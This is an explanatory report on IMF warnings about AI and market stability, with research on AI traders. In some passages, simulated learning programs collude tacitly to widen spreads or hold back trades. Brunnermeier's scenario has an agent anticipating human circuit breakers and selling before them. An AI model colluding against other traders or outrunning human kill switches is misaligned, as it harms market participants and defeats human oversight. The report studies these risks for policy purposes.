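By then the IMF's publicity was largely about other subjects. The full *Global Financial Stability Report*, released on 22 October, had "Artificial Intelligence" in its title, but in remarks the IMF (2024) recorded for the release, Adrian talked about uncertainty, debt and interest rates and didn't mention AI. He called for closer supervision of nonbanks, including hedge funds, a recommendation also made in the AI post, but he gave their borrowing and risk-taking as the reasons.

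The press briefing that day seems to have had a similar emphasis. The IMF's *Transcript of Global Financial Stability Report October 2024 Press Briefing* (2024) covers subjects including market volatility, China's property sector and central banks' bond holdings. The IMF's *Daily Briefing* (2024), a newsletter for the annual meetings, concentrates on the gap between calm markets and an uncertain world. The same concern dominated Adrian's interview with The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates. Fitzgerald's article on the interview, *Summer markets rout raises fears of potential shocks, senior IMF official says*, doesn't mention AI. The chapter had been out for a week by then, and reporters had the US election and the August sell-off to ask about.

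Mosk, one of the post's four authors, later presented the work at the 2024 Singapore FinTech Festival. According to GFTN's summary of the talk, *Applications of AI*, he gave much more attention than the post had to dependence on a few companies. He said the three largest providers of computing infrastructure had over 70 percent of their market, and ten traders accounted for 90 percent of volume on a European exchange. He used the recent CrowdStrike disruption to illustrate what could happen if many financial firms relied on the same provider. He also described how a fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly moved US share prices in May 2023, and warned that programs monitoring social media could amplify false news.

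## How Adrian restated the argument by 2026, and what newer evidence shows

Adrian returned to the subject twice in the summer of 2026, during his last months as head of the Monetary and Capital Markets Department. His basic trade-off had not changed. In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Portugal, on 30 June, Adrian (2026) said that AI shortens the time between information, decision and action, which may make markets more efficient in normal times but may amplify stress in bad ones. On 23 July the IMF published *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, a blog post signed by Adrian alone. A New Zealand site reprinted it under a different headline, about oversight, data and coordination.

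Adrian's view of autonomous trading had changed the most. In Shanghai in 2024, he had thought trading without human oversight was far off. In Sintra, he treated agentic trading, in which AI systems choose and carry out strategies with little human direction, as something regulators should prepare for. He warned that such systems might collude when they trade with one another, and that their strategies might change too quickly for central banks to follow. He didn't say that either had already happened. The July post still describes AI's effect on trading to date as evolutionary.

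Adrian also worried more about markets where assets are harder to sell. Generative AI speeds up coding and back-testing (trying a strategy on past data), so firms can launch and drop strategies sooner. He thought fast trading might therefore spread to private and over-the-counter markets, where circuit breakers and kill switches (which shut off a trading program) may work less well. In 2024 he had presented this spread mainly as a benefit, though the chapter had already pointed out the weaker safeguards.

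Faster development would also make supervision harder. If a firm replaces its trading strategies every two weeks and its supervisor surveys them once a year, the strategies will change about 26 times between surveys.

In the July post, Adrian suggested that future flash crashes may come less from coding errors than from many AI systems reacting in parallel to the same information. The danger is not new, since the selling program in the crash of May 2010 also did what its owner had set it to do, but AI could make programs react faster and more alike.

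The post's main evidence doesn't appear to be new either. Adrian wrote that "IMF analysis" shows some AI-based funds rebalance much faster than traditional strategies, but he gave no figures, dates or data set. The claim closely matches the 2024 finding on AI-driven ETFs, so it probably rests on the same small funds. He added that faster rebalancing amplifies swings when many models respond to similar signals, which the 2024 data could not show.

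Adrian set three priorities for central banks and supervisors. The first was to strengthen oversight of AI in trading, lending and their own supervisory work. The second was to find out more about how firms use AI, which suppliers they share and whether their strategies move together. The third was to cooperate internationally on cyber defence and on keeping services running. He wanted stress tests to cover the speed and interaction of AI systems, but did not repeat the 2024 recommendations on margin and circuit breakers.

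Adrian's more original warning in the post is that regulation itself could make firms more alike, if supervisors favoured a short list of approved AI providers. A cautious supervisor might well do this, since three well-tested models are easier to check than 60 unfamiliar ones. But a flaw in one of the three could then affect a large part of the market.

In an MNI interview published the day after the Sintra speech (Pinol's *Policymakers Must Not Stifle AI*), Adrian also warned that rules designed only around the worst scenarios could stifle productivity gains.

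### How trading programs could learn to collude

Adrian offered no evidence for his warning about collusion, but economists have studied it in simulated markets. In the best-known work, by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, the traders are programs that use reinforcement learning, which means they try different actions and repeat those that earn the most. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of this research, the programs learned to trade less aggressively when they had valuable information. They made more money than traders should when competing with each other, without any agreement, communication or intent to collude.

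Two trading programs can each make more money if they both hold back. Suppose both correctly estimate that a share priced at $100 is worth $112, and every 10 shares they buy push the price up by $1. If they compete, each buys 40 shares, the price rises to $108, and each makes $160. If each buys only 30, the price rises to $106 and each makes $180, but the price ends up further from the share's true value.

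Either program could make still more, $202.50, by cheating and buying 45 shares while the other bought 30. In the first kind of collusion that Dou and colleagues found, the programs learn to respond to cheating by trading more aggressively afterwards, so a program that cheats earns less in the long run than one that keeps colluding. This worked only when prices were not too efficient and the gap in information between traders was not too large.

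The second kind, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity", involves no threats. A program might buy aggressively, lose money through bad luck, and seldom try again, so it never learns that aggressive buying usually pays off. If all the programs learn in the same flawed way, they all trade too cautiously, and each profits from the others' caution. This can persist even in efficient markets. Regulators would also find it hard to challenge, because it involves neither an agreement nor a punishment. However, a firm with a better program would have a strong incentive to trade more aggressively, so this kind of collusion may be fragile outside a simulation.

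Market makers could do something similar. In *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024), Rama Cont and Wei Xiong simulated competing market makers that learn by trial and error. The simulated market makers settled on wider gaps between buying and selling prices than competition should produce, which would make trading more expensive for everyone else.

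These results weaken the "more efficient" half of the IMF's argument more than the "more volatile" half. When programs hold back, prices absorb news more slowly, the opposite of what Abbas and colleagues expected. Adrian's link between collusion and systemic risk is harder to support from this work. Dou and colleagues found that collusion harms liquidity, and a less liquid market is more vulnerable to a shock, but their result is about profits and prices, not crashes.

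### Whether AI traders follow the crowd

The argument about volatility depends on AI traders doing the same thing at the same time. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) of the Federal Reserve tested one version of this by repeating a 2009 experiment with four language models. In the original, 32 finance professionals traded an asset without knowing its true value. Each received a private clue about the value and could see the history of trading.

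The models acted rationally on their own clues in 61 to 97 percent of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. The professionals set their clues aside and responded to other traders' trades in about 20 percent of their decisions, while the models did so in no more than 9 percent. When the models did respond to others' trades, they traded against the trend.

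This is encouraging, but it doesn't address the IMF's main worry. The traders in the experiment had separate clues, whereas in a real sell-off many programs may read the same headline at once. If each program acts on its own reading, they could all sell together without any of them following the crowd. Hansen and Lee recognised this danger but did not study it.

The models' independence also depended on their instructions. When Hansen and Lee told them how to maximise profit, as a trading firm presumably would, they became more willing to follow others when that was profitable, but were still reluctant. The models also had human quirks, making very few rational decisions when red stood for good news and green for bad. If models from different companies share such quirks, they could make the same mistake at the same time.

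Other researchers have let AI traders set the price themselves. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, filled each market with 20 copies of one model, testing six models in turn, and compared the results with 19 markets of human traders. The asset was always worth 14, and traders had enough information to work that out. The average price in the human markets was typically off by about 21. The error was less than 1 with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 5 with GPT-3.5, the worst of the six. When the researchers mixed all six models, prices stayed near 14 in two of three runs, but the third produced a bubble.

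Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, studied 15 models in a market where six traders forecast the price of an asset worth 60. The price is the average forecast plus 3 (the dividend), divided by 1.05 (to allow for 5 percent interest). If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so a shared mistake turns out to be nearly correct. A trader who sticks to 60 then earns nothing, because any forecast more than 7 away from the price earns zero.

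On their own, the most capable models mostly forecast 60 or close to it, while some middling ones produced bubbles. Saxena and colleagues then put six different models in one market and ran it 50 times. In about half the runs, the price rose above 300 and stayed there for at least three rounds, although only two of the six models produced bubbles when trading with copies of themselves. Some bubbles appeared after a long calm. People did worse in the original experiment, producing bubbles in five of six markets, but that is a small sample.

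The capable models had started following the trend too. Gemini 3 Flash, which always forecast 60 among copies of itself, switched to trend-following when the researchers put it with five copies of a bubble-prone model, Qwen3-14B. It predicted the others' forecasts, earned more than they did, and made the price swings worse. GPT-5 Mini also switched, but more cautiously, and it earned less and dampened the swings. So a better trader can make a market less stable, and a variety of models protects less against herding than it might seem to.

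Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, used almost the same market as Henning and colleagues but with 14 newer models, and found more human-like behaviour. The models expected recent price rises to continue and sold winning shares too readily while holding on to losers. They also acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors do. That could speed up selling in a panic, because people who turn pessimistic often do nothing for a while.

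Ouyang and Sui could make bubbles smaller by instructing the models to avoid particular biases, or larger by encouraging those biases. They suggest that regulators could require the protective instructions. The idea is appealing because instructions are easy to change, but firms would want to change them back if they reduced profits. Giving every model the same instructions could also make the models more alike, which Adrian feared would result from a short list of approved providers.

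None of these experiments is a good test of a flash crash. The traders in Saxena and colleagues' market only made forecasts, and Ouyang and Sui did not let theirs borrow, so neither study could produce the forced selling that leverage causes. Trading also took place in rounds, so speed gave no advantage. Supervisors would learn more from the orders that AI-driven funds place during a sharp fall, especially if they could compare them with those of similar funds run by people.

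### Whether people could still read prices

At a policy session hosted by the Atlanta Fed (2026), one speaker made the usual case for AI making markets more efficient. The speaker argued that AI makes financial information cheaper to produce, so investors get more precise signals about companies' future profits and prices become more informative.

Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier questioned this in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), which he wrote for the Jackson Hole symposium, an annual gathering of central bankers in August. His central idea is "asymmetric understanding", meaning that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to understand or predict the agents.

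Prices are informative partly because people can infer from them what traders know. If a company's shares jump 8 percent, other investors can guess that someone has learned good news, because they know roughly how profit-seeking traders respond to it. Rajan, in slides discussing the paper, suggested that AI agents might undermine this kind of reasoning. If the buyers are AI agents following strategies that nobody can interpret, the jump might reflect good news, an attempt to provoke other programs, or something no human has a concept for. Companies and central banks would then find it harder to use prices as a guide.

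However, a price could become more accurate and still become harder to interpret. An 8 percent jump might prove exactly right when the company reports its profits a year later, even if nobody understood it at the time. Brunnermeier's argument is therefore strongest where people need to know why a price moved. For example, a central bank that sees bond yields rise needs to know whether investors expect inflation or are short of cash, because the two call for different responses.

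His policy advice goes well beyond Adrian's. He thinks circuit breakers and kill switches are partly an illusion under asymmetric understanding, and wants separate markets to preserve a human fallback. His scepticism is reasonable, because an agent that can predict when people will halt trading could sell before they do. But even in good times, splitting buyers and sellers between separate markets usually makes it harder to trade in large amounts.

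Brunnermeier presented all this as an extreme scenario to prepare for, and he thinks AI's advantages probably outweigh its risks. Saphir, reporting for Reuters, noted that the paper was heavy on philosophy and had few of the equations usual at Jackson Hole. The paper shows how the "more efficient" half of the argument could fail, but offers no data showing that it has.

### What regulators have done since 2024

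Regulators have made clearer progress on outside suppliers than on trading itself. In his July post, Adrian reported that several authorities, including the European Central Bank and the Bank of England, had extended their operational resilience rules to critical outside companies, including AI and cloud providers. This partly does what the chapter had recommended. He also mentioned supervisors in France, Portugal, Germany and Japan who use machine learning to spot anomalies in securities and derivatives data.

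IOSCO published a report on AI in capital markets. In its announcement, carried by Finextra as *Iosco publishes report on artificial intelligence in capital markets*, IOSCO said some regulators were applying existing rules to AI while others were writing new ones. The report listed dependence on outside suppliers among the most commonly cited risks. IOSCO left possible tools and recommendations for its next phase.

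Mapping has probably moved more slowly. Abbas and colleagues asked for maps in October 2024, and Adrian was still calling for a system-wide map of shared dependencies in July 2026. He wrote that policies needed to catch up, and Central Banking quoted the phrase in its headline, *Central banks' AI policies must 'catch up' with times*.

### AI as an investment

By late 2026, the IMF's most prominent warnings about AI and markets concerned investment in AI rather than trading by AI. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) summarised the October 2026 *Global Financial Stability Report* in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*. They warned that disappointing profits could trigger a fall in AI-related shares, and that borrowing and circular deals could make it worse. In a circular deal, one AI company might invest in another that promises to buy its products. The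 IMF reviewed 14 such deals, which involved about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue.

In Sintra, Adrian had been fairly relaxed about share prices. He didn't think they looked like a classic bubble, because profits had kept beating expectations and investors were still distinguishing AI's likely winners from its losers. He was more concerned that large technology companies were taking on long-term debt to buy chips and data centres that might soon be obsolete. A sudden fall in AI shares is also the kind of shock that might make AI-driven funds sell together.

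Cyberattacks had also become more prominent. PYMNTS's *IMF Warns Governments to Keep Close Watch on AI Threats* quotes Adrian in April 2026 urging governments to be "extremely proactive" on cybersecurity, as banks began testing Anthropic's Mythos models. In October, Vamvakidis and Wu wrote that in over 70 percent of reported cases that year, software providers had almost no time to fix a weakness before attackers used it, more than double the 2021 share.

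Adrian had left his post by then. Lawder reported for Reuters on 8 June that Adrian would step down on 31 August, and in September the IMF (2026) said it intended to appoint Isabel Schnabel of the European Central Bank to succeed him from 4 January 2027. A November interview, Jeffery's *The IMF's Tobias Adrian on the rise of new financial stability risks* (2026), describes him as an IMF adviser and lists AI among the risks he sees, alongside strained public finances, leverage and geopolitics.
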